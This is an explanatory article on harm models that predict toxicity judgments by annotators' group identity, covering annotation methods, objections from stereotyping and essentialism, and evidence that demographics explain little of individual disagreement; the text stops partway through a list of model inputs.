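# Stereotyping and essentialism in AI harm models that predict by group identity

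## What is a harm model conditioned on group identity?

A harm model is a machine-learning model that predicts whether, or how strongly, people will judge a text harmful, toxic or offensive. Publishers and online platforms use harm models to give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments and let readers filter what they see. One of the most widely used is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It gives each comment a toxicity score. A toxic comment is one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation (Perspective API, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) calls the service the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically in research. It will shut down after 31 December 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition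 Period*).

A group-conditioned harm model makes a prediction that depends on a stated identity group, such as a race, gender or religion, instead of giving one score for all readers. The same comment can get a high score for Muslims and a low one for everybody else. The main reason for building such a model is that members of the group a text attacks are typically well placed to say whether it does harm, but they may be a small fraction of the people who labelled the training data (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023, *When the Majority is Wrong*). But *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement in language data, warns that building demographic groups into a model can reinforce the boundaries between groups, hide differences of opinion within them and intrude on the privacy of the people who supply the labels.

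### From many judgments to one label

A harm model learns from the judgments of annotators, who are usually crowd workers. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose the texts, define what they are looking for, and write a labelling scheme with guidelines. They then have several annotators label each text, measure how much the annotators agree, and merge each text's labels into one, often by majority vote.

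Many later projects have reused the dataset from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2021). In it, 17,280 annotators in the United States rated the toxicity of 107,620 English comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale. The annotators also answered a survey about their demographics, beliefs and experience of harassment. Most datasets lack such a survey, which limits what people can build from them.

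*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes the raw labels as a grid with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. A cell holds 1 if that annotator called that text harmful and 0 if not, and many cells are empty because nobody labels everything. Majority voting replaces each row with its most common entry, and the standard harm model learns to predict this majority-vote label from the text alone. A three-to-two split and a unanimous vote can produce the same label, which doesn't record who was on which side. Davani and colleagues also note that the model can receive contradictory labels for similar content even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. If two sentences share a phrase but are labeled by different annotators, one panel may find the phrase offensive and the other may not.

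Majority voting is used partly because the standard training formula uses one correct answer per example. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how Americans evaluate political images, observes that this is a weak reason, since replacing the single answer with the proportions of annotators who gave each answer takes a one-line change to the code. In her account, majority voting became the default because annotation platforms delivered single labels and most projects inherited the convention.

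Some disagreement between annotators is carelessness, and voting would do little damage if most of it were. Xu and Jurgens sort the causes into the text, the task and the annotator. A short post may lack the context to settle its meaning. Unclear guidelines lead to different readings, and a finer rating scale produces more disagreement than a yes-or-no question. Annotators also contradict themselves, and Xu and Jurgens cite work on four language tasks in which people did so around 25% of the time.

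Other differences are systematic. Kumar and colleagues found that, with other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for annotators who identified as LGBTQ+. If other annotators would call a comment toxic half the time, LGBTQ+ annotators would do so about 62% of the time. The study also found that people who regularly saw others being harassed were less likely to call a comment toxic, and concluded that no single trait or experience determines how a person judges such comments.

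### Perspectivism, weak and strong

Perspectivism keeps individual annotators' labels and treats their disagreement as information. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) divided it into a weak and a strong form in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. According to the survey by Frenda and colleagues, weak perspectivism only collects and analyses the individual labels, while strong perspectivism also uses them to train or test models, or both.

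Sirotkina's paper, from May 2026, distinguishes weak from strong approaches differently. A weak approach acknowledges that annotators differ, and perhaps gives some more weight than others, but still produces one label per text. A strong approach predicts a spread of labels or a separate answer for each group. This is close to the 2021 text, in which the weak form also ends in a single label, mostly by some kind of vote. The difference matters for models like the one Davani and colleagues built, which learns from every annotator's labels and then takes a vote among its own predictions. Such a model is strong by the survey's definition but would be weak by Sirotkina's single-output criterion, although she lists such models among the strong methods. The survey's wording is easier to apply because it depends on what a model has learned from, which stays the same however its predictions are turned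 into a final answer.

Neither form requires sorting annotators by identity. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), for instance, clusters annotators who tend to agree with one another and trains on the clusters. A group-conditioned harm model goes further than perspectivism requires, because its builders decide in advance that race, gender or religion is the right way to divide the annotators.

### Three probabilities and ten annotators

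Harm models differ in which of three quantities they try to estimate. The vertical bar reads "given".

- **P(harmful | text)** is the chance that an annotator drawn at random from the whole pool calls the text harmful.
- **P(harmful | text, group)** is the chance that a randomly drawn member of a particular group does.
- **P(harmful | text, person)** is the chance that one particular person does.

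A model trained on majority-vote labels learns to predict the chance that *most* annotators would call the text harmful, which is slightly different from the first of these targets.

Suppose ten annotators label a text about a minority, and two of them belong to that minority. Those two are the in-group annotators, and the other eight are the out-group annotators. Both in-group annotators call the text harmful, and so does one out-group annotator.

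| Annotators | Number | Called it harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Out-group | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| All | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The majority-vote label is "not harmful", by seven to three. A model trained on that label learns to predict that the text is not harmful, while one trained on the group rates learns to predict that it is harmful to the minority and mostly harmless to everyone else.

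The pool's rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the annotators (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 30%). The verdict therefore depends on who was recruited. With the same group rates, the vote would flip to "harmful" if in-group members made up more than about 43% of the pool. Group rates can also describe individuals poorly, as the 12.5% rate does for the out-group annotator who objected to the text. That annotator is a dissenter, someone whose judgment differs from the most common one in their group.

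Two people are also very little evidence about a group. If only half of the minority would call this text harmful, two members picked at random would both do so one time in four. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 100% for two out of two, and from below 1% to about 53% for one out of eight. These intervals overlap, so the groups might not differ at all. Real datasets can rely on nearly as few people. Frenda and colleagues describe a hate-speech dataset of 1,120 tweets about Brexit in which three Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom represent the targets and three researchers with western backgrounds serve as the control.

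Builders of harm models therefore cannot rely on the ratings of a single text alone. Methods for conditioning on a group differ mainly in where they get the missing evidence.

### Separate labels or layers for each group

The most direct method is to recruit annotators from each group separately and train a model on each group's labels. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) did this with three pools of annotators in the United States: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from news sites, for a total of 382,500 ratings. For each pool, the researchers trained a copy of BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict the fraction of that pool's ratings that marked a comment "toxic" or "very toxic".

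Each model takes only the text as input and outputs a score that estimates P(harmful | text, group). The user selects the group by selecting the model. Each model learns its own connection between wording and harm from its pool's ratings of thousands of other comments.

The pools could disagree completely about a comment. One comment noted that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white. Every African American annotator marked it toxic, and no control annotator did. The ratings were reversed for a sarcastic remark that a man was not brown enough to count as a terrorist. Goyal and colleagues chose both examples from the hundred comments with the widest gaps, so they are extreme cases. To keep the pools separate, they also put annotators who were both African American and LGBTQ into only one pool.

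One variant needs less computation because the annotators share most of the network. In one version of the model by Davani and colleagues, a shared encoder turns the text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator turns those numbers into that annotator's predicted label. This estimates P(harmful | text, person) and needs no identity data. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) adds a layer for each group between the encoder and the output layers, so a prediction for a woman in the data uses the shared encoder, then a layer shared by all the women, then her own output layer. The paper's title refers to the error of inferring what an individual thinks from a group's average.

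This kind of model takes a text and an annotator's identifier and group, and predicts whether that annotator would label the text toxic. Training adjusts the encoder using everyone's labels, each middle layer using one group's labels, and each output layer using one annotator's labels. Orlikowski and colleagues trained separate models for gender, age, education and sexual orientation on labels from 5,002 annotators. To estimate the share of women who would label a text toxic, a user would have to average the predictions for the women in the data. The model has no output layer for anyone who was not one of its annotators.

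### Annotators' traits as input

Fleisig and colleagues avoid that restriction by describing the annotator to the model. They use a single network for all annotators, and its input is one string containing the annotator's survey answers about life online, a sentence or two of demographic description, and the text to be rated. The description might be of a white woman aged 55 to 64 who has a bachelor's degree, is politically independent, is a parent, and considers religion very important. The network predicts the rating that such a reader would give, from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). Each annotator's rating of each comment is a separate training example. The network learns from these how traits and wording together affect the rating, so the evidence about a group comes from everyone who shares some of its traits.

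A second network, which Fleisig and colleagues trained on a separate collection of posts with labelled targets, predicts which group the text is about. It outputs the group as text, and a lookup table standardises variant wordings. The program then searches the annotators' descriptions for members of that group and predicts their ratings. In the ten-annotator example, it would identify the minority, find the two annotators who belong to it and report their predicted ratings. In *Jury Learning*, an earlier system by Gordon and colleagues (2022), a person instead chooses which kinds of annotators sit on a simulated jury.

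Fleisig and colleagues described each annotator by seven demographic traits and survey responses, and fewer than 9% of the distinct profiles in their data belonged to more than one annotator. Their model is therefore conditioned on something close to a person, even when the user reads the result as the opinion of a group. They wrote the traits as English sentences instead of coded categories to make use of associations about different groups' experiences that the network had learned from its pretraining text. Those associations may be accurate or may be stereotypes.

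*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also feeds annotators' traits to a model, and uses the toxicity ratings of Kumar and colleagues as one of its two datasets. For comparison with other models, it labels every rating above 0 as "toxic". Orlikowski and colleagues used ratings from the same source but counted only those of 2 and above as toxic. A comment that someone rated 1 therefore counts as harmful in the first project but not in the second, so a figure for P(harmful | text, group) means little without knowing the cut-off.

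### Demographic prompting

The last method, demographic prompting, needs no annotators. A researcher tells a general-purpose language model to answer as a person with given traits. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) includes both a plain prompt and a demographic one. The plain prompt defines hate speech, presents a text, asks how people are likely to label it and requests a 0 or a 1. The demographic prompt adds a line with the annotator's personal background. In this basic form, the model is not trained further, so its evidence about the group is whatever it retained from earlier training. But the paper also tests versions tuned on annotators' real labels.

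Prompts have become more elaborate. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) has the model first estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how a broad pool of annotators would split. The model then states whether the described annotator's group would find the post more offensive than the pool does, less offensive, or about the same. Finally, it answers yes or no. In the notation above, the model estimates P(harmful | text) and then whether P(harmful | text, group) is higher, lower, or about the same. The instructions are to give the rating of "a specific annotator", but the prompt describes that annotator only by a list of traits, so the model's answer is about the group rather than the individual.

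Because the description is just words, it need not match anyone who rated the text. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested the method on seven datasets, five of which had no annotator profiles, so it used profiles from another dataset for those. The answers for those five show how a description changes a model's output, but there are no ratings by the described people to compare them with. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) uses only data that links each rating to the annotator's gender, age, race and education, so the model's answers for, say, women can be compared with the spread of ratings that women gave the same text.

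## What is wrong with predicting what a group finds harmful?

Suppose a group-conditioned harm model gives a comment a high score for Muslim readers, and a moderation tool turns that score into the sentence "Muslims find this comment offensive." Critics make four different complaints about such sentences, and often run them together:

- **The inference objection:** what a group thinks on average does not reveal what one member thinks.
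- **The respect objection:** judging people as samples of a group wrongs them, even when the judgment is correct.
- **The natural-kind objection:** the sentence presents a social category as if a shared inner nature explained its members' opinions.
- **The feedback objection:** publishing such sentences can harden the category they describe.

Each complaint needs its own reply. More accurate predictions would weaken the inference objection, for example, but would leave the respect objection untouched.

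### From a group's average to one member

The inference objection has two premises:

1. A group-conditioned harm model estimates what share of a group would call a text harmful.
2. Unless that share is 0% or 100%, any particular member could judge the text either way.
3. Therefore nobody can deduce a particular member's judgment from the estimate.

Inferring what individuals are like from statistics about their group is called the ecological fallacy. Researchers usually trace the idea to the sociologist W. S. Robinson, although the name came later. His *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used figures from the 1930 United States census for people aged ten and over. Across the country's nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Across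 individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. Divisions with a higher percentage of foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.619), even though foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely to be illiterate (0.118).

The two figures can differ this much because an area's percentages do not show how many residents have both traits. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents in this data. From those totals alone, anywhere from zero to 76,000 Black residents could have been illiterate, and the census counted 4,000.

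Robinson also gave an equation that connects the two correlations. Rearranged, it reads:

r = η₁η₂ · rₐ + √(1 − η₁²) · √(1 − η₂²) · r_w

Here r is the correlation across individuals, rₐ is the correlation across areas, and r_w is the average correlation among individuals within an area. The two η values measure how strongly each trait clusters by area, from 0 (every area has the same percentage) to 1 (everyone within an area is alike). When people in the same area differ widely, the η values are small and the correlation across areas contributes little to the correlation across individuals.

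Most group-conditioned harm models do not make exactly this mistake. Robinson compared areas, while these models usually learn from labels that their builders can link to individual annotators. A researcher would make that mistake by seeing that forums with more women receive more complaints and concluding that women complain more. Xu and Jurgens cite Robinson to warn more broadly that group identity does not uniformly predict how an individual annotator behaves.

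Robinson's figures also illustrate the broader mistake. About 16% of Black Americans in his table were illiterate, compared with just under 3% of white Americans. Despite this large difference, anyone who assumed that a particular Black American was illiterate would have been wrong about five times in six.

A defender of harm models can accept all this and still find the estimate useful. If 62% of Muslims would call a comment offensive, and a moderator knows only that a reader is Muslim, 62% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that this reader would call it offensive. The moderator goes wrong by treating the estimate as a certainty, or by keeping it after learning something more specific about the reader.

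One weakness of this defence is that everybody belongs to many groups. The rates for a text might be 35% for retired people, 45% for Catholics and 62% for lesbians. A retired Catholic lesbian belongs to all three groups, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which rate applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Combining the three traits describes her more closely but leaves fewer annotators to estimate from.

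### Judging a person as a sample of a group

The respect objection would stand even if the model were always right:

1. Respecting people as individuals requires giving weight to their own choices and stated opinions, when that evidence is available and relevant.
2. Anyone who substitutes a group prediction for a person's stated opinion gives that opinion no weight.
3. Therefore the substitution wrongs the person, whether or not the prediction is correct.

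The opening premise adapts legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). Eidelson sets two conditions for treating someone as an individual. We must give reasonable weight to evidence of how they have used their autonomy to shape their life, and we must not judge what they will choose in a way that belittles their capacity to choose for themselves. He allows statistics about groups as evidence alongside what we know about the person.

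Suppose a woman reports a comment as abusive, and the platform closes her report because its model estimates that only 20% of women would call the comment harmful. Her report was the best available evidence about whether the comment harmed her, and the platform ignored it. Now suppose the platform uses group estimates to choose a starting filter for a new user who has not yet expressed any preference. This does not violate Eidelson's condition about evidence, because she has made no choices for the platform to ignore. It would violate that condition if she changed the setting and the platform changed it back.

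Whether either case counts as stereotyping depends on the definition. In *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004), the philosopher Lawrence Blum defines a stereotype as a false or misleading generalisation about a group that people hold in a way that resists counterevidence. He argues that people who stereotype see a group's members through a narrow, rigid image and miss their individuality and the variety within the group. By this definition, a model that its builders regularly retrain on new labels is not clearly a stereotype, because counterevidence can change its output. A moderator who trusts the model over what users tell him might still be stereotyping them.

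In *What Is a Stereotype? What Is Stereotyping?* (2015), Erin Beeghly defends a broader definition, in which to stereotype is to judge people by their group membership, whether or not doing so is wrong. A pharmacist who asks a woman whether she might be pregnant before selling her a medicine is judging her by her group, and few people would object. Critics say that Beeghly's definition leaves out the ordinary idea that stereotyping is always bad, but she considers this omission an advantage.

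Her definition is more useful for harm models, because people can agree that a prediction is a stereotype and then discuss whether it wrongs anyone. Software cannot disrespect anybody, so any wrong lies with the people who deploy it. An estimate about a group becomes a judgment about an individual only when somebody applies it to one.

### Treating a social category as a natural kind

Stereotyping concerns what people in a group are like, and essentialism is the belief that the group has a fixed inner nature that makes them that way. *When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority*, a psychology paper on how Black people think about white people, uses gold to explain essentialism. Gold is a natural kind, meaning that an underlying structure makes it gold and causes its characteristic appearance. The paper credits the psychologists Rothbart and Taylor with the theory that people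 often mistake gender and ethnic categories for natural kinds. For example, someone could believe that men are competitive because schools and employers reward boys for competing, whereas an essentialist would say that men are competitive by nature.

Applied to harm models, the objection goes like this:

1. A group-conditioned harm model attaches a fixed label to each person and returns one answer for everybody who has that label.
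2. That format implies that the members share a nature which explains their answer.
3. Races, genders and religions have no such nature, because history and institutions shape what it means to belong to them.
4. Therefore the model misrepresents what kind of thing the group is.

Lin (2024), a psychologist, makes a version of this argument in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, where he criticises proposals to replace human research participants with language models. Researchers who use demographic prompting instruct a model to act as a "Black woman" or a "White man", as if these labels described innate, unchanging and uniform groups. Lin calls this the "identity essentialization fallacy". He argues that it hides the variety within a group and can reinforce stereotypes and exaggerate the differences between groups.

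Lin thinks that race, gender and class shape people's thoughts and behaviour, so he wants researchers to consider identity but add context. He suggests replacing "Black woman" with descriptions such as a young entrepreneur from Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion and community development, or a young Black woman who works in a male-dominated technology company.

These richer descriptions create problems for harm models. The entrepreneur's description no longer mentions race or gender, so the answer cannot show how Black women would judge a text. The technology worker's description mentions both, but it also gives the model more material for stereotypes, such as assumptions about women in male-dominated jobs. Lin himself warns that a persona may reflect the prompter's assumptions about which parts of an identity matter. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson have tested whether the answers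 to such prompts match what group members say.

For models trained on annotators' labels, the objection applies to the data. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Alex Hanna, Emily Denton and colleagues (2020) criticise researchers for treating race as a fixed attribute of individuals when it is a product of institutions and of relations between people. They also point out that "race" can refer to several things, including how people identify themselves and how strangers classify them. An annotator might identify as Native American but look white to most people she meets. Her family's history might affect how she reads a comment about Native Americans, while her experience of harassment in the street depends more on what strangers see. A dataset with one column for race cannot distinguish how she identifies from how strangers classify her.

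Boundaries between groups raise a similar problem. Goyal and colleagues assigned annotators who were both African American and LGBTQ to a single pool. Doing so did not require a belief in racial essences, but a reader who sees only the separate results could easily imagine that the two groups have no members in common.

### A shared position without shared opinions

The weakest premise is that a model's format implies a belief about human nature. A statistical claim need not be essentialist. An insurer can charge more in one postcode than in another without believing that postcodes have inner natures. Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ annotators had higher odds of rating a comment toxic, and one possible explanation is that many of them have been harassed. This explanation concerns how other people treat them, so the difference might shrink if the harassment stopped.

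The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), explains how a group can matter without having an essence. She argues that social structures place people in similar positions, for instance by affecting which jobs they can get or how the police treat them. People in similar positions tend to have similar experiences and similar knowledge of society. Young calls this a social perspective and distinguishes it from interests and opinions. A perspective influences which questions people ask and what they notice, but does not determine their conclusions. One of her examples is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American newspaper. Its contributors disagree about many issues, but the paper approaches events from a recognisably African American perspective.

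Young's account gives builders of harm models a good reason to recruit members of the group that a text attacks. Because they share a perspective, two Black annotators might both recognise a coded insult that white annotators miss. They might still disagree about the label, with one calling the comment harmful and the other calling it pathetic but harmless.

A harm model predicts the label, so Young's account supports collecting judgments from group members much more strongly than it supports reporting a single group verdict. To preserve what the two annotators share, a dataset would also need to record their reasons, such as a note that the phrase is a coded insult.

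### Why "women find this offensive" is a special kind of sentence

"Women find this offensive" is a generic, a statement that attributes something to a group without saying how many members it applies to. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* contrasts "All boys play with trucks" with "Boys play with trucks". A single boy who ignores trucks disproves the first sentence but not the second. Likewise, one woman who is not offended does not disprove "women find this offensive", and it is unclear how many such women would.

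The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that generics express a basic way of generalising that does not depend on counting. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although very few mosquitoes do, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (Allaway, Taneja and colleagues, 2023) explains her view that people readily form generics about dangerous or harmful qualities after only a few cases, and assume that every member of the group is disposed towards the quality, including those who never show it.

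This is why Leslie, a co-author of that paper, thinks generics about people invite essentialist beliefs. Hearers look for something in the group itself to explain the statement, and treat members who don't fit as exceptions. But being offended by a comment is not dangerous, so the part of her theory about harmful qualities fits "Scots are drunkards" better than "women find this offensive". Her broader claim about generics could still apply to both.

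Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) tested that broader claim in *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism*. They invented a group called Zarpies, whose members varied in race, ethnicity, age and sex, so that participants could not rely on existing stereotypes. In two of their three studies, four-year-olds and adults learned about Zarpies from a picture book. Some participants got generic sentences, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs". Others saw the same pictures with sentences about one individual, such as "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs".

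The researchers then measured essentialist beliefs, for example by asking whether a child born to Zarpies but raised by other people would grow up to have Zarpie traits. Both children and adults gave more essentialist answers after the generic sentences. In the remaining study, the researchers led some parents to hold essentialist beliefs about Zarpies and asked them to talk about the group with their children. These parents used more generics than other parents did. Essentialist beliefs could therefore pass from parent to child through ordinary conversation.

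Generic statements about a group may encourage essentialism even when they are positive. In *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (2025), a review, Rhodes and co-authors argue that even "Girls are great at math" can lead children to see girls and boys as fundamentally different kinds of people. For *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping* (2026), Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children. Children whose parents used more generics about gender had stronger essentialist beliefs and stereotypes, even when the generics were neutral or went against stereotypes. The researchers recorded families' conversations instead of running an experiment with assigned sentences, so something else about the parents could explain the link. If the effect is real, "women don't mind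 this joke" would carry the same risk as "women find this joke offensive".

Other experiments suggest that generics do not always lead to essentialism. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented group, using generics about either biological or cultural traits. The generics always convinced the children that the traits were not accidental, but the four- and five-year-olds thought that members had learned the traits from the people around them. Older children attributed biological traits to an essence and cultural traits to upbringing. Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues, in *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs*, add that generics have less influence when the speaker attributes a group's features to outside structures.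 Opinions about online comments seem more cultural than biological, so a reader might take "women find this offensive" as a fact about women's experiences.

The 2012 studies do not show that harm models make anyone more essentialist. Participants learned about an unfamiliar group from a book, whereas a moderator already has beliefs about women and Muslims. The studies also measured beliefs about traits such as a fear of ladybugs, not decisions about content. Many harm models output only a number, such as a score of 0.8 for women. The score becomes a generic only when a designer, researcher or journalist puts it into words that way, so they can easily avoid the problem.

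Adding "but some women disagree" may not be the best way to counter a stereotype. Allaway and colleagues asked crowd workers to imagine being moderators and choose replies to stereotypes, using 227 pairs of a post and the stereotype it implied. The most popular replies widened the claim to people in general, as in "lots of people can be vain", and the least popular listed exceptions. Many of the machine-written exceptions were wrong, but the ranking stayed the same when the researchers excluded replies that the crowd workers had marked as incorrect. The study measured which replies people preferred and did not test whether any of them changed a believer's mind. The results suggest that a harm model could report how many men also object to a comment next to the figure for women.

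### When a description changes the group it describes

The feedback objection is about what happens after people read the output:

1. People treat the output of an AI system as a scientific finding about a group.
2. Outsiders adjust how they treat the group in response, and members adjust how they behave.
3. Therefore publishing the output can make the group seem more uniform, or become so.

The philosopher Ian Hacking called this kind of process a looping effect. Tactical Tech, a non-profit that studies the social effects of technology, summarises one of his examples. Researchers in nineteenth-century France investigated the supposed biological and criminal basis of homosexuality, and governments turned their reports into official statistics. According to Hacking, those statistics influenced homosexuality itself.

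Keyes, Hitzig and Blell similarly argue in *Truth from the machine* that when people see AI as a source of truth, it can make biased ideas about identity look natural and give them public legitimacy. Their case studies are scientific attempts to use AI to identify autism and homosexuality. One is a program whose builders said it could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The paper about it received 305 citations in under two years and coverage in newspapers including *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. Citations can be critical, so they are better evidence of attention than of belief.

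A feedback loop in a harm model might begin when a platform announces that Muslims find a certain kind of joke harmful. Moderators and journalists come to expect Muslims to object. Muslims who enjoy the jokes keep quiet, and some younger Muslims learn that objecting is part of being a good Muslim. When researchers next collect labels, Muslim annotators agree with one another more than before, and the model appears to have been right from the start. No step is implausible, but this is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by asking comparable samples of annotators to rate the same jokes before and after such an announcement, including some annotators who had not heard about it.

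Harm models also differ from the systems that Keyes and colleagues describe. The face program predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs. A group-conditioned harm model predicts how people will judge a text, usually starting from identities that annotators reported themselves, and does not try to infer anyone's identity. If its score only helps order a moderator's queue, the public never sees the score and cannot react to it, although the moderator might. Publishing figures about a group can also help its members. Without ratings from Black users, nobody could show that a platform's filter ignores what Black users find harmful.

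### One estimate, two sentences

How much of each objection remains depends partly on how the output describes the group. Consider two sentences that a tool could produce from the same invented estimate:

- "Muslims find this comment offensive."
- "An estimated 62% of Muslim readers in the United States would call this comment offensive and 38% would not. Among other readers, an estimated 41% would call it offensive."

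The longer version reports how opinion divides within the group. This largely answers the inference objection, because anyone who reads it can see that a given Muslim reader might be among the 38%. The objection applies again if the platform hides every comment that more than half of a group would call offensive, because 62% then has the same effect as 100%.

The respect objection does not depend on the wording. Neither sentence judges an individual, and a moderator could use either to dismiss what a particular Muslim says about the comment.

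The natural-kind objection is weaker against the longer version, which is not a generic, limits its claim to one country, and includes a figure showing that many other readers object too. The criticism by Hanna and colleagues still applies, because the longer version puts converts, Shia Muslims and people who are Muslim mainly by family background under one label. Including an explanation, such as recent attacks on mosques, might help readers see the difference as a result of circumstances, if there is evidence for that explanation.

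The feedback objection still applies almost completely, since Hacking's example was about official statistics. It may even be stronger, because a precise percentage can look more scientific than a loose remark about what Muslims think.

Xu and Jurgens describe existing models that predict a distribution of annotators' labels for each text. Training typically rewards such a model for matching individual annotators' labels and for keeping its predicted distribution close to the observed one. For future work, Xu and Jurgens suggest estimating disagreement separately within social subgroups.

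A distribution of opinion is also different from uncertainty about the estimate. A figure of 62% could come from 8 out of 13 Muslim annotators, which would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 86%. The longer sentence would be the same if the figure came from 8,000 out of 13,000, so it should also include the number of annotators or the interval.

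## How well does group identity predict one person's judgment of harm?

Suppose 60% of group A and 45% of an equally large group B find a comment harmful. The best guess based on group alone is "harmful" for members of A, which is right 60% of the time, and "not harmful" for members of B, which is right 55% of the time. Across both groups, these guesses are right 57.5% of the time.

Someone who ignores the groups knows only that 52.5% of all readers find the comment harmful, so they would guess "harmful" for everybody and be right 52.5% of the time. Although the groups differ by 15 percentage points, knowing a reader's group raises accuracy by only 5 points, to 57.5%, so more than four guesses in ten are still wrong.

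Another way to express this uses variance, a measure of how much people's answers differ. Count "harmful" as 1 and "not harmful" as 0:

- The total variance is 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.2494.
- Each group's rate is 0.075 away from the overall rate, so the variance between groups is 0.075² = 0.0056.
- Group membership explains 0.0056 ÷ 0.2494, or about 2.3%, of the variance.

The other 97.7% is disagreement among members of the same group.

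### Why a real difference can predict so little

The difference between A and B could still be beyond reasonable doubt. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would give a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 19 points for the gap. Surveying 100,000 from each would narrow the interval much further but would not improve guesses about individuals, because a larger survey does not make the members of a group more alike.

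Two people picked at random, one from each group, will agree about the comment 49% of the time. In 33% of pairs only the member of A will object, and in 18% only the member of B will. Some gaps between groups don't help with yes-or-no guesses at all. If 75% of one group and 60% of the other judged the comment harmful, the best guess for a member of either group would be "harmful."

Groups usually disagree much less than in the extreme cases that Goyal and colleagues picked out, where two groups disagreed completely. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (October 2026) found that no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how different people labeled the same text. That maximum came from a dataset with annotators in 21 countries. The maximums in the other two datasets were 1.7% and 2.6%.

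The same researchers compared pairs of annotators and found that two annotators agreed about a text 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. Pairs from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups. The difference in the invented example is 2.25 points (51.25% against 49%), so the example is fairly realistic.

### Real groups against shuffled groups

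A single trait may explain little and still be worth adding to a model. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the group layers described earlier. They took 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 annotators from the dataset of Kumar and colleagues, an average of about 22 labels per person, and compared three versions of the model:

- **Baseline:** no group layers.
- **Real groups:** one layer for each gender, for example, or for each age band.
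- **Shuffled groups:** the same layers, but with annotators assigned to them at random. Each group kept roughly its original size.

The researchers scored the models with macro F1. For each label, F1 combines the percentage of the model's uses of the label that were correct with the percentage of true cases it found. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "toxic" and "non-toxic". Because 70% of the labels in the sample were "toxic", a model that always answered "toxic" would be right 70% of the time but would have a macro F1 of only about 42.

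| Annotators | Baseline | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (2,450) | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Men (2,116) | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Non-binary people (23) | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

Using real groups did not significantly improve scores over either alternative for any gender, age band, level of education or sexual orientation. For women, the three scores differed by at most 0.2 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 1.2 points. For most groups, the shuffled version had the highest average score. The figures for non-binary people are unreliable because there were only 23 and their scores varied by 6 to 7 points between runs.

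The shuffled version is the right control because group layers add information about who belongs together and also make the network larger, by 590,592 adjustable numbers per group. If the real groups had scored 65 for women, the extra size alone might have been the reason. Shuffling keeps the size but removes the connection between people's traits and their layers, so any advantage of real over shuffled groups must come from the traits.

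In this experiment, group identity added little when the model already had a person's own labels. A woman's earlier ratings, for example, may already reflect whatever her gender contributes. This is compatible with the result in *Jury Learning*, by Gordon and colleagues, which used the same dataset and found that adding individual identities to group information improved predictions substantially.

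Orlikowski and colleagues accept that a group's rate can be a useful starting estimate for an individual. The comments they studied covered toxicity in general, and they expect group information to help more when the texts are about the groups in the model. A platform usually needs predictions about people who have never labelled anything for it, so it may have only a starting estimate for them.

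### Known annotators and new ones

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested both kinds of people. They combined five datasets in which annotators in the United States judged offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment or the safety of chatbot conversations. Together these contain 147,297 labels by 2,614 annotators. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict each person's label from one of four inputs:

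- the text alone
- the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education
- the text and an ID number for the annotator
- the text, the four traits and the ID number.

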